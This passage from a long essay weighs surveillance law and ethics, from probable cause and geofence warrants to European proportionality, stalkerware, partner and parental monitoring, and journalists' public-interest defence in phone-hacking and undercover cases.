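The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a numerical probability. The legal scholar Orin Kerr quotes it as saying that the standard is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Kerr defends the refusal partly because judges see only what the police put in the warrant application, and have to use their intuition to allow for what is missing. Goldberg (2013), in *Getting Beyond Intuition*, reports other defences of a vague standard, such as that it lets officers use their experience and that a percentage would give a false sense of precision. Judges may also avoid a number because they are "afraid of math".

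Goldberg thinks the case for vagueness mostly disappears when the police use a technique with a measurable error rate, such as a drug-sniffing dog. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 percent of cars that contain drugs and 5 percent of cars that don't. If 10 cars in 1,000 contain drugs, the dog will alert to 9 of them and to about 50 of the others, so a car it alerts to has only a 15 percent chance of containing drugs. If the police use the dog only on cars that already look suspicious, and one in five of those contains drugs, the chance rises to 82 percent. A judge who knows only that the dog is "reliable" can't tell whether the chance is closer to 15 percent or 82 percent.

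The difficulty is greater for the detective's evidence about the garage, because nobody has measured how often boxes unloaded after a burglary contain stolen cameras. Any probability a judge assigned would mostly reflect the judge's own confidence. Judges might still benefit from comparing their numbers, since one who thinks probable cause means 80 percent is applying a stricter standard than one who thinks it means 30.

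### Where the first evidence comes from

The detective needs evidence before she can enter the garage, so she has to find it without going in. American law makes this possible because it does not count many investigative methods as searches. Officers may question neighbours, watch a house from the street, fly over a garden or go through rubbish left at the kerb, all without any particular grounds. They can also stop someone on reasonable suspicion, and what they learn may give them probable cause.

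Company records have been another important source. In two cases from the 1970s, *Miller* and *Smith*, the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment claim over bank records or lists of the numbers they dial, because they chose to give that information to the company. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, poorly describes what customers think they are agreeing to.

When a court rules that something is not a search, it lets the police do it without evidence, but people may still have reason to complain. Cholbi called going through a neighbour's trash prying, and legal permission for detectives to do it doesn't make it polite. But whenever courts protect a new kind of record, the police lose a way of getting the evidence they need for a warrant. Much of the argument over phone tracking has therefore been about the definition of a search.

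### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

Officers have always been free to follow a car on public roads. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had put a radio beeper in a container to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search. But the Court left open how it would rule on more powerful tracking.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS device to a Jeep that Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, was driving. They had a warrant, but they installed the device a day after the warrant expired and outside the area it covered. They tracked the Jeep for 28 days and collected more than 2,000 pages of data. Five justices held that this was a search because the police had trespassed on the vehicle. An overlapping group of five thought that tracking someone for so long invaded his reasonable expectation of privacy,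 whether or not anyone touched the Jeep.

The second view is close to what lawyers call the mosaic argument, which a lower court had accepted in the same case. A car parked outside a church hall one Tuesday reveals little about its driver, but it reveals a good deal if it is there every Tuesday at seven, when Alcoholics Anonymous meets. Anyone in the street could have seen each visit, but almost nobody would have seen them all. Before GPS, following someone for a month took a team of officers, so the police rarely did it, and people could reasonably expect them not to.

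*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied similar reasoning to phones. Police investigating a series of robberies got records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. One carrier handed over 127 days of records, which contained nearly 13,000 locations. The Court held that getting these records was a search, which generally required a warrant. People carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and because carriers keep records on everyone, the police can trace somebody's past movements even if they didn't suspect him at the time. People also can't realistically avoid creating these records, so the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine.

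The holding, however, covered seven days or more of records and left shorter periods undecided. The lack of a clear threshold is the weak point of the mosaic argument. If a tenth sighting completes a picture that the first nine did not, the police must know in advance which sighting will complete it. They might also avoid the limit by requesting six hours of records and then another six.

### Everyone near the bank

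A geofence warrant starts with a place instead of a suspect. The police draw a boundary around the scene of a crime and require a company to say whose phones were inside it. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police learned little from witnesses and security footage except that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. In June they got a warrant for data from Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres, an area of about seven hectares that included a church.

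Google first gave the police an hour of data, without names, for the 19 users it had found inside the circle. The officers chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of data on them, including where they had been outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

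The police were slightly less restrained than these numbers suggest. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. An appeals court opinion published by FindLaw explains that Google had to search all its Location History data to find those 19. Over 500 million people had turned the service on.

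In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided, six to three, that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It was more precise, recorded about 720 positions a day, and could show which floor of a building somebody was on. Kagan also compared it to a personal journal, because users consulted it to remember where they had been.

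The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a lot, and that an officer who opens a front door and sees only the rug has still searched the house. Since the police could pick any two hours from a complete record, keeping the request short did little to limit their power. The Court also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, even though users had to turn the service on. Google repeatedly prompted them to do so, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

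This reasoning no longer depends on the mosaic theory. The difficulty of saying when a series of sightings becomes a search had been an objection to protecting people against long tracking, but Kagan treated it as a reason to protect them against short tracking too. Her argument also resembles Macnish's worry about archives, since much of the danger lies in what the police could look up, regardless of what they choose to look up.

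Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data and that the police had asked mainly about a public place. He also asked why phone locations should have more protection than bank records, which can reveal visits to a psychiatrist just as well. The majority said that location records are different, but the difference looks small for someone who pays for everything by card. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the reasonable expectations test. He considered the data Chatrie's property, like a diary left in someone else's care. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls Alito's warnings of upheaval overblown and the decision a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

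The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, which is the harder part of the case. The government says there was probable cause to believe that Google's database held useful information, which is plausible because the robber had apparently been on his phone. But if the robber was one of the 19 users, each had on average about a 5 percent chance of being him, compared with 11 percent for the nine and 33 percent for the three. If probable cause has to apply to each person whose movements the police examine, the first step probably fails. If it only has to apply to the database, as it would to a garage, then a fair probability of finding one robber can justify looking at any number of other people.

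The other people should probably count when a judge decides how wide the search may be. Nineteen people near a bank for an hour is a modest number, but the same circle around a railway station might contain thousands. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supported the government and argued that a geofence warrant can be specific enough if it is narrow in time and space, though he found the second step in this case less clear. In *Rights Groups to Supreme Court*, the ACLU argues that such warrants are never permissible.

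The second and third steps have a more obvious fault. The warrant directed the officers to "attempt" to narrow the list but did not specify how, so they chose whose movements to follow and whose names to learn without going back to the magistrate. Three of the nine users had travelled to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that these two steps violated the Fourth Amendment. It would have taken the police little effort to return to the magistrate with 19 anonymous tracks and explain which ones looked like a robber's.

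The case went back to the appeals court, which has set it for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Chatrie may gain nothing even if the warrant was invalid. The trial judge found that it "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. This change probably protects its users more reliably than the ruling does.

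### The European test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, but it doesn't set a fixed amount of evidence needed to justify interfering with them. A court first asks whether the state has interfered with the right, then whether the interference had a legal basis that people could find and understand, and then whether it had a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means it must answer a pressing need and be proportionate to the aim.

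A practice can pass the earlier steps and still fail the last. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the DNA and fingerprints of two unconvicted people, one of them a boy arrested at eleven. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that detecting crime was a legitimate aim. But it found it disproportionate that the police could keep such records indefinitely, no matter how minor the suspected offence or how young the suspect.

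Under Article 8's proportionality test, the existence of a less intrusive method also counts against a search. An American magistrate who finds probable cause for an ordinary warrant need not ask whether the police could have learned the same thing simply by asking, though the federal wiretap law has a similar requirement. The seriousness of the crime matters too under Article 8, which makes the test more sensitive but less predictable. A government that describes its aim as national security starts with an advantage.

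*Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021) shows how the test works when there is no suspect. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, campaign groups and journalists challenged GCHQ's bulk interception of communications. The court divided bulk interception into four stages: collecting the messages, applying search terms to them, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what the analysts found. It held that the interference with privacy begins at the first stage and grows more serious at each later one, so collecting messages that nobody reads still interferes with privacy, though less seriously than reading them.

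The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk without reasonable suspicion about anyone, because agencies use the method partly to discover threats they don't yet know about. But it required safeguards at every stage of the process. The British system failed for three reasons. A government minister approved the warrants, rather than someone independent of the government. The applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. And analysts could use terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior approval inside the agency.

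The first of these objections is familiar from American warrants, and the other two resemble Jackson's complaint about the officers in Virginia. But the court's bargain gives up an important protection for people who have done nothing to invite inquiry. An independent official can check that a search term serves the stated purpose, but cannot exempt these people, because the system does not require grounds for suspecting someone before collecting her messages. Whether supervision makes up for this loss depends on how often the supervisor refuses permission.

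### Inquirers without a judge

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a shop owner or a spouse unless they are acting for the government. Article 8 is also addressed to states, but the European court holds that states must protect people's private lives from one another, so it has had to assess surveillance by employers. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket was losing thousands of euros a month, and the manager hid cameras over the tills. Ten days of film led to the dismissal of 14 employees. The court found no violation of Article 8, because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct, the losses were large, and the cameras covered a small area for a short time. It added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify hidden cameras.

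Private inquirers need more than a hunch to justify a search, even though, unlike the police, they can't send anyone to prison. The risk of prison is why trials require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Probable cause limits the search itself, before anyone has been punished, and people object to a stranger in their bedroom whether or not he can arrest them. Private inquirers can also do serious damage. An employer can take away someone's livelihood, and a spouse can break up a home. Their weaker powers may still justify requiring something like reasonable suspicion, instead of probable cause, for a limited check.

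The easiest part of a warrant to copy is writing down the reasons for a search beforehand. A shop owner who writes down why he suspects a cashier and what he expects to find may notice that his reasons amount to disliking her. He also can't pretend afterwards that he was looking for whatever he found. Even without a court, he can apply the European question about less intrusive methods by considering whether checking the till receipts would be enough.

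The magistrate is harder to replace. At HP, the lawyer responsible for ethics was running the investigation himself, so he was hardly independent. A large company can give the decision to someone outside the inquiry who has the authority to refuse. A small shop may have only an outside adviser, and a husband who suspects his wife may have only a sensible friend. Like a magistrate, the friend will hear only one side. But he will probably see the wife socially soon, and telling him about the suspicion may hurt her more than the search would.

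Exclusion is harder still, because nobody can decide to forget what they have read. An employer can at least promise in advance not to act on anything outside the purpose of a search. If he searches a cashier's belongings for stolen cash and finds a pregnancy test, he must not let it affect her shifts or prospects. She has no way to check that he has kept his word, so he has a reason to look in the till before searching her belongings.

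## Monitoring partners and children

When a husband suspects his wife, he rarely asks a friend to approve his search first, and a mother wouldn't expect to need approval to go through her son's phone. Both feel that the relationship entitles them to look. The mother has the better argument, because she has authority over her son and a duty to protect him, whereas neither spouse has authority over the other. But her argument weakens as he grows up.

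### What stalkerware collects and how it hides

Stalkerware is software that lets one person secretly monitor another person's phone. Installing it usually takes a few minutes alone with the phone, though some abusers give their partners new phones with the software installed. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, examined 8,421 samples of Android stalkerware that a coalition of security firms and victims' groups had collected by December 2022. About 91 percent could track the phone's location, 70 percent could capture text messages and 54 percent could read the call log. Some 43 percent took screenshots, and encryption doesn't protect against this because messages are readable on the screen. Just over a third could take photographs with the phone's camera.

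About one in eight could also report when the phone entered or left an area marked on a map. An abuser could mark the victim's home to learn when she goes out, or a women's shelter to learn if she goes there for help. These figures describe what the code can do, and many samples are versions of the same app, so the figures don't show how often abusers use each function.

The person who installs the app does much of the hiding. A few of the samples contained only instructions for installing stalkerware on a phone and switching off notifications that might reveal it. One commercial app, SpyFone, appeared in the phone's settings as "System Service", which few people would risk deleting.

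Removing stalkerware may put a victim in more danger. The abuser will notice that the reports have stopped, and stalkers may escalate when their methods fail, according to earlier research that Jadhav and colleagues cite. Deleting the app also deletes evidence. Kaspersky, which sells software that detects stalkerware, therefore advises people in *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) not to remove it immediately and to contact a support organisation from a device they trust.

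### How common it is

Abusers who spy on their partners mostly do it without stalkerware. In November 2026 a German group that campaigns against digital violence published a survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reports that digital violence had come up in 51 percent of their consultations. According to *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), for every 100 consultations involving technology, the professionals mentioned an abuser signing in to a woman's accounts or using her phone about 91 times, Bluetooth trackers 6 times and stalkerware 3 times. The most common single method was to link her messaging app to the abuser's computer, using an ordinary feature that takes little time to set up and shows him her chats from then on.

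The professionals estimated these figures from their previous four weeks of work, and those who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Counsellors are also least likely to hear about stalkerware that works well. Schwarzbeck's headline says that half of all violent partners use technology, which goes beyond the survey. The survey covered only women who had sought help, and some of the abusers were relatives, neighbours or colleagues.

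Surveys of the general population give very different figures depending on the question. The European Union's survey on violence against women used more than 114,000 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2024. FRA's *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women*, a press release from the EU's fundamental rights agency, states that partners had monitored or tracked the location of 10.2 percent of women. The full report, EIGE's *EU gender-based violence survey*, explains that interviewers asked women whether a partner ever insisted in a controlling way on knowing where they went, and mentioned phone tracking only as an example. The figure can therefore include women whose partners did not track them electronically but repeatedly phoned to ask where they were.

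In eight countries, interviewers also asked women whether anyone had tried to track or spy on them, for instance with an app or a hidden device, and 0.8 percent said yes. The true figure is probably higher, because interviewers told women to leave out anything they had already mentioned, and women who never discovered the tracking could not report it. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites an older American survey that counted stalking by any means and found that partners had stalked 13.5 percent of women and 5.2 percent of men.

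Kaspersky's counts show that stalkerware is in use around the world, but they are a poor guide to whether it is declining. The company counted 127,000 affected users over five years, including more than 34,000 in 2024 and 2025 together. The yearly average fell from about 31,000 until 2023 to about 17,000 since. But Kaspersky detects stalkerware only on phones that run its own software, and the United States banned sales of that software in 2024. According to heise online's *Kaspersky report*, the 2023 figures came from users who volunteered their data, and could include the same phone more than once.

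Spying often accompanies other abuse. *Digitale Gewalt in Beziehungen*, by the German women's shelter association Frauenhauskoordinierung, reports that digital violence occurs in most cases of partner violence its members see. The EU survey counts controlling where a woman goes as psychological abuse, along with insults and intimidation. Of women whose current partner had abused them psychologically, 34.5 percent had also experienced physical or sexual violence from him, compared with 0.9 percent of other women. These figures give a woman reason to treat a partner's checks on her location as a warning, though they don't show that a man who checks will go on to hit her. The wish to control her may explain both, and the figures cover other kinds of psychological abuse too.

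### SpyFone and pcTattletale

American authorities have mostly pursued the companies that sell stalkerware. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission banned SpyFone and its head, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. SpyFone's customers could secretly read the texts, photographs and web history on someone else's phone, and send messages in that person's name. In 2018 an intruder got into the company's server and reached data on about 2,200 people, including photographs and audio recordings, which exposed people whose partners had spied on them to a stranger as well. Zuckerman told customers that he was working with security firms and would cooperate with the police, but he did neither.

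In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the commission to lift or loosen the order. He said that his new businesses had nothing to do with collecting data, and also that the order's data security rules burdened them. The commission replied that the two claims could not both be true, and noted that he had already failed to comply for a time. It refused his request on 8 December 2025, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025).

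Criminal cases are rarer. Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, sold software that recorded video of everything its target did on a phone or computer. He advertised it on YouTube as a way to catch a spouse who might not be honest. An undercover agent posed as a customer and marketing partner to find out what Fleming was willing to sell, much as housing testers pose as renters to test letting agents. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. That April a judge fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served (Smalley, *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*), along with supervised release (CyberScoop, *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*). The last maker convicted before him, in 2014, was fined $500,000.

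A $5,000 fine is unlikely to deter others in the business, though the investigation behind the case covered more than 100 companies. Neither case involved action against customers. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to repeatedly put someone under digital surveillance without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The law will apply to a husband who spies on his wife as well as to the company, but it may not cover him if she never finds out, because it requires that serious harm be likely.

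### Reasons for spying on a partner

Many people who monitor a partner think they are the injured party. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums where people traded advice on monitoring partners. In three of them, people discussed monitoring as a way to investigate infidelity.

Suppose a wife suspects that her husband is having an affair. She doesn't need proof to ask him about it, sleep elsewhere or leave him because, unlike an employer dismissing someone, she doesn't have to justify ending the relationship. She needs to decide whether she wants to stay with him, and that depends partly on how he answers. He may lie, and she may stay another ten years because she believes him. If she has found a hotel bill he cannot explain, one look at his messages with the person she suspects would be understandable,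 and perhaps excusable. Stalkerware is much harder to excuse, because it would also show her what his sister tells him about her own depression, and would keep doing so for as long as the wife left it running.

The risk of infection from an affair seems a better reason. But his messages are poor evidence of whether he has infected her, and she can get tested at a clinic without opening anything of his. Some infections take weeks to show up, so she may need to test again and use protection in the meantime.

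Fear of violence is the best reason to monitor a partner. A woman who has left a violent man may need to know whether he has found her new address. If she could find out by looking at an account he left open on her laptop, I don't think he could complain, because his threats made it necessary. But secretly monitoring a violent man is dangerous if he notices, so she may be safer if someone else finds out for her. In England and Wales, for example, people can ask the police whether a partner has a history of violence, under a scheme known as Clare's Law.

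Someone gathering evidence of abuse usually doesn't have to pry. She already has the threatening messages her partner sent her, and she can photograph her own injuries and the list of devices signed in to her account. It is less clear whether recording a conversation she takes part in counts as prying, and some American states forbid it unless everyone agrees, but she learns nothing from the recording that he didn't say to her face. She also knows what the evidence is for, and can stop when she has enough for a lawyer or a court.

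A partner who wants reassurance has no such stopping point. Finding nothing on Monday doesn't rule out that she deleted something or will write to someone on Tuesday. He may honestly believe that he is protecting himself, but some abusers say the same, so his stated motive is weak evidence. Whether he would stop after a search that turned up nothing is better evidence, because someone who would simply search again isn't looking for an answer.

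### When sharing a location is not a free choice

Many couples openly share their locations to see who is nearer the school or when to start dinner. This wrongs nobody if both want it. But agreement can be worthless even when the sharing is open. A woman might switch it on because her boyfriend shouts at her whenever he doesn't know where she is. He hasn't deceived her, and anyone who checked her phone's settings would think she had consented.

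When a woman shares her location with her partner, whether she agreed at the start matters less than what would happen if she stopped. If she can turn the sharing off for an afternoon without explaining, her agreement is probably real. If he would treat a blank map as proof that she was cheating, she is in the same position as a cashier who is free to refuse a locker search but would lose her job for it. It makes little difference that she can see his location too if only one of them is afraid of the other. Monitoring that a couple agrees on after an affair is easier to defend than indefinite sharing driven by jealousy, because the couple has usually given it a purpose and an end.

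Apple's Safety Check lets iPhone users review who can see their location and stop all sharing at once, but *Digital abuse by partners and family members* warns that stopping may alert the person tracking them. A phone that could send a plausible false location would protect victims of abuse better, but it would be equally useful to a husband hiding an affair.

### Why parents may look, and why less each year

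Parents don't wrong a baby by using a baby monitor. A small child can't judge whom to trust, so somebody has to do it for her, and her parents may look at almost anything that bears on her safety. But they hold this authority for her benefit, so a father who reads his daughter's messages to find out what her mother says about him is misusing it, even if she is only seven.

As a child gets better at judging for herself, the main reason for her parents' authority weakens, and monitoring can harm her more. A fourteen-year-old who writes in a diary about a crush, or about not believing in God, is working out who she is. The interest Marmor describes, in choosing which side of oneself to show to whom, is stronger at that age than at almost any other. She also needs practice at keeping and sharing secrets while mistakes still do fairly little harm. But her judgment develops unevenly. She may handle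 her friendships well and still be easily taken in by an adult who is skilled at flattery, so her parents may have lost the right to read her diary but still have the right to ask who sends her money.

Software sellers blur this difference between a child and an adult. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) tested 20 parental control apps that are unavailable in Google's official store, and eight matched known indicators of stalkerware. Four apps from the store also matched, including the popular family tracker Life360. A match doesn't show how a family uses an app, and many teenagers know that Life360 is on their phones. But the hidden apps are just as suitable for spying on a wife as for monitoring a child.

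### How parents come to know things

For decades psychologists found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and what they were doing, and many concluded that parents should keep a closer watch. In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that these studies had measured what parents knew but not how they learned it. They surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. The parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them, and this openness was more closely linked to low delinquency than the parents' questions or rules were.

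A single survey can't show whether openness or good behaviour came first. Teenagers who have done nothing wrong may be more open because they have less to hide. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk therefore followed 938 Swedish pupils and their parents over two years. They reported in 2010 that children's disclosure predicted what parents later knew, but parents' efforts to monitor them did not. Disclosure also predicted changes in delinquency. This is better evidence, but a child may still talk at thirteen because a parent asked patient questions at nine, and a study that starts at thirteen would miss that.

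Skyler Hawk and colleagues studied snooping more directly, following 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents. When the adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later, and in the mothers' case this was partly because the children had become more secretive. If that is right, parents who snoop to learn more about their children end up knowing less. But the adolescents were reporting how they felt, and a moody thirteen-year-old may both resent his mother more and tell her less, whether or not she snoops.

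The same difficulty affects studies of monitoring apps. A survey of 215 American parents and their teenagers, published in 2018, found that teenagers whose parents used the apps had experienced more online harassment and unwanted sexual approaches. The apps may have driven teenagers to riskier places, but parents may equally have installed the apps after something frightening happened. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by offering an app to some families at random and later comparing them with the rest.

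There are also exceptions. Robert Laird and colleagues found in 2010 that parents' questions were associated with less antisocial behaviour among teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised and didn't think their parents had much right to ask. Nearly all of this research is about delinquency, and it may not apply to grooming. A teenager who shoplifts may tell his parents less because he is ashamed, whereas an adult who is grooming a child teaches her not to tell.

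### Consenting for a child

American federal law allows someone to record a phone call if one person on the line consents. Several courts let a parent give that consent for a child, a doctrine called vicarious consent. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a divorced mother recorded her fourteen-year-old daughter's calls with the father and stepmother. A federal appeals court accepted the doctrine, but only where the parent has a good-faith and objectively reasonable belief that recording is necessary and in the child's best interest. It sent the case back because the two sides disagreed about whether the mother had been protecting her daughter or spying on her former husband.

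New York's highest court narrowly took the same view in 2016, in a case that shows the doctrine at its best. A father phoned the mother of his five-year-old son. The call connected without anyone speaking to him, and he heard and recorded her boyfriend threatening to beat the boy. Washington State, which requires everyone on a call to consent, reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. A mother had used the base of a cordless phone to listen to her fourteen-year-old daughter's call with a boyfriend, and heard him discuss a robbery. The state's supreme court held that the mother's evidence was inadmissible and reversed the boyfriend's conviction.

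The Washington court protected the other party to the conversation, whom the doctrine of vicarious consent tends to leave out. Even if a mother can consent for her daughter, she can't consent for the daughter's boyfriend or best friend. This hardly matters when the recording is of a violent man with a five-year-old, but it matters a good deal when two fourteen-year-olds are discussing their parents.

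In 2021, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child said that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and in keeping with the child's evolving capacities. It also warned that tracking tools may keep children from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. Parents can easily miss this harm. A boy whose father hits him, for example, needs to be able to ask for help without his father reading the question. The committee can't enforce its guidance, and the United States has never ratified the convention it is based on.

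The same worry applies to alerts from chatbots. In September 2025 OpenAI let parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can't read the conversations, but if the system detects signs that a teenager may harm himself, human reviewers look at the case and may alert the parents, without sending them the transcript. This is more restrained than Samaritans Radar, because the teenager has agreed to link the accounts and the warning goes to people with a duty to look after him instead of to any follower who signed up. But his parents may still get a false warning that he may be suicidal, and even a correct warning may go to a parent he is afraid of.

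### A father who fears grooming

A father might notice that over two months his 15-year-old daughter has begun taking her phone into the bathroom. She also has expensive new headphones that she says a friend gave her, and she once mentioned Leo, whom she met in an online game and who "gets her". Her father is afraid that Leo is a grown man. If he is right, she could be in serious danger, so he should act on much weaker evidence than he would need before searching her room for cigarettes.

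He can start by telling her what he has noticed and asking about Leo. He should say right away that she isn't in trouble, because groomers often tell children that their parents will be furious, and an angry father would confirm it. He can offer to look at Leo's profile with her, or suggest that she show it to an aunt she trusts. He can also ring a child protection helpline for advice before he says anything to her. The research on disclosure supports this approach, and she is old enough to understand the danger and help him judge it.

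If the father asks his daughter first, she may warn Leo, who may tell her to delete everything or bring forward a meeting. If the father has already seen a train ticket to a town where they know nobody, or a message in which Leo threatens to publish her pictures, he shouldn't wait for her permission to open her conversation with Leo, because secrecy now protects Leo more than it protects her. He still has no reason to read her messages to her best friend. If he finds sexual pictures of her, he should leave them where they are and call the police, since copying them may be a crime even for a parent.

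The remaining covert methods are worse. Stalkerware would record everything his daughter does for weeks when he needs one question answered tonight, and it might pass her photographs to a company as careless as SpyFone. Posing as her to draw Leo out could frighten him off or spoil a prosecution, and the police can do it better.

Leo may turn out to be Leonie, a sixteen-year-old girl his daughter is in love with. In that case his fear was mistaken, and he has learned something his daughter had not chosen to tell him. He should admit that he looked, apologise for what he saw, and let her decide when her mother hears about it. He should tell her about the search even if Leo is exactly what he feared. She will probably find out anyway when the police ask for her phone, and by then she will badly need an adult who hasn't been keeping secrets from her.

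## Journalists and open-source investigators

The father who opens his daughter's conversation with Leo wants to protect her, and few people need to know what he finds. Reporters mostly investigate strangers and intend to publish what they find. Publication makes an intrusion or a mistake much worse for the person concerned, but it also gives reporters a justification that spouses lack, which journalists call the public-interest defence. For example, voters may need to know that a minister takes bribes, and the minister is unlikely to disclose it. The defence is most persuasive when a newsroom has worked through it before investigating, rather than after somebody complains.

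### The defence as a procedure

Most British newspapers have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. The current version, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), requires editors to justify any intrusion into someone's private life without consent. It also bans using hidden cameras, intercepting messages and opening digital files without consent. Reporters may generally misrepresent themselves only in the public interest, and only when they can't get the material by other means. Editors can claim a public-interest exception to all these rules.

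The public interest includes exposing crime or serious impropriety, protecting public health, and preventing people or organisations from misleading the public. It also includes contributing to "a matter of public debate", which could cover almost anything. When editors adopted this wording, Inforrm (2015) objected that it would excuse stories about unfaithful footballers. The list does little to rule out such stories, so the defence depends heavily on the questions an editor must answer next.

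*The Editors' Codebook* (2026), from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, sets out these questions and describes how IPSO has applied them. In one case, *The Sun* sent a reporter undercover to a training day at Pell & Bales, which ran call centres for charities. Olive Cooke, a charity campaigner, had recently killed herself, and reports of her death had described how many requests for money she received.

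The newspaper first needed a reasonable belief, based on credible evidence, that it would uncover something in the public interest. It had no evidence that Pell & Bales was breaking the law, but the company had worked for three of the charities that contacted Cooke. The newspaper then had to consider whether open methods would be enough. Editors decided that only someone inside the call centre could see how it normally operated. The deception also had to be proportionate. The reporter spent one day learning about sales techniques and didn't collect private information about anyone.

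The Code makes the editor responsible, even when a freelancer does the work. At *The Sun*, the head of features took the plan for the investigation to the editor, the head of legal and two other senior colleagues. Senior staff met again before publication, because deciding to publish is a separate step from deciding to investigate, and a newspaper can breach the Code even if it publishes nothing. IPSO rejected the company's complaint, although the reporter had found nothing illegal.

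An editor should also keep a record, such as an email or memo, of the decision, the evidence behind it and the expected public interest. What an investigation uncovers can't justify it afterwards, just as what American police find can't justify a search. But editors are poor substitutes for the magistrates who approve search warrants, because editors want the story. The press regulator IPSO offers confidential advice beforehand, but editors may ignore it, and IPSO rules only afterwards.

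IPSO may also struggle to check an editor's grounds. In 2014 Alex Wickham, a reporter for the political website Guido Fawkes, posed on Twitter as a young Conservative woman and exchanged explicit pictures with Brooks Newmark, a government minister. Newmark resigned after the *Sunday Mirror* published the story. IPSO found the deception justified at every stage but, according to Press Gazette, never learned who Wickham's sources were. The fake account also used photographs of real women who had not agreed to this, and the public had no need to see their faces.

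The more a reporter deceives or intrudes, the stronger the justification has to be. IPSO judged that a reporter who walked into a shop as a customer and found cannabis flowers on sale had used very little subterfuge. By contrast, InPublishing's *PCC upholds complaint against Sunday World* describes a ruling by IPSO's predecessor against a newspaper that secretly filmed a private sex event, whose organiser ran a legal business.

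An investigation can satisfy the Code and still be unlawful. English law has no public-interest defence for intercepting someone's messages, so a reporter who intercepts them for an excellent reason has to rely on prosecutors deciding not to charge them.

### Listening to voicemail for stories

During the 2000s, staff and contractors of the *News of the World*, a British Sunday newspaper, listened to other people's voicemail. Phone companies let customers hear their messages from another phone by entering a PIN, and many customers never changed the default. If a customer had changed it, Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator on the paper's payroll, could ring the company and pose as a colleague to have the PIN reset. Hewlett-Packard's contractors used similar impersonation to get phone records.

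A court jailed Mulcaire and the royal editor of the *News of the World* in 2007. The paper blamed a single rogue reporter, but police later found thousands of names in Mulcaire's notes. In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, while she was missing in 2002. The *News of the World* closed within a week.

Most of this hacking fails the Code's first question. The paper usually chose people because they were famous or knew someone famous, and listened to their messages hoping to find a story. It would have discovered a serious crime only by luck. Listening also exposed the people who had left the messages, whom the paper might never have heard of.

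Dowler's was the one case in which the paper could have had a serious purpose, since almost anyone would forgive a reporter who hacked a phone to find a missing child. But at the 2014 trial of Andy Coulson, a former editor, prosecutors said that staff had heard a message suggesting Dowler was looking for factory work, and had sent reporters to look for her before telling the police. If so, finding her was probably not the paper's main aim.

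### Food Lion's meat counter

In 1992 producers of *PrimeTime Live*, a programme on the American network ABC, heard that the supermarket chain Food Lion was putting new dates on old meat and grinding expired beef in with fresh. Two of them, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, used false work histories to get jobs in its stores. Dale wrapped meat for a week and Barnett worked at a deli counter for two. They filmed about 45 hours with hidden cameras, and ABC broadcast scenes that seemed to confirm the allegations. Food Lion said the programme was misleading.

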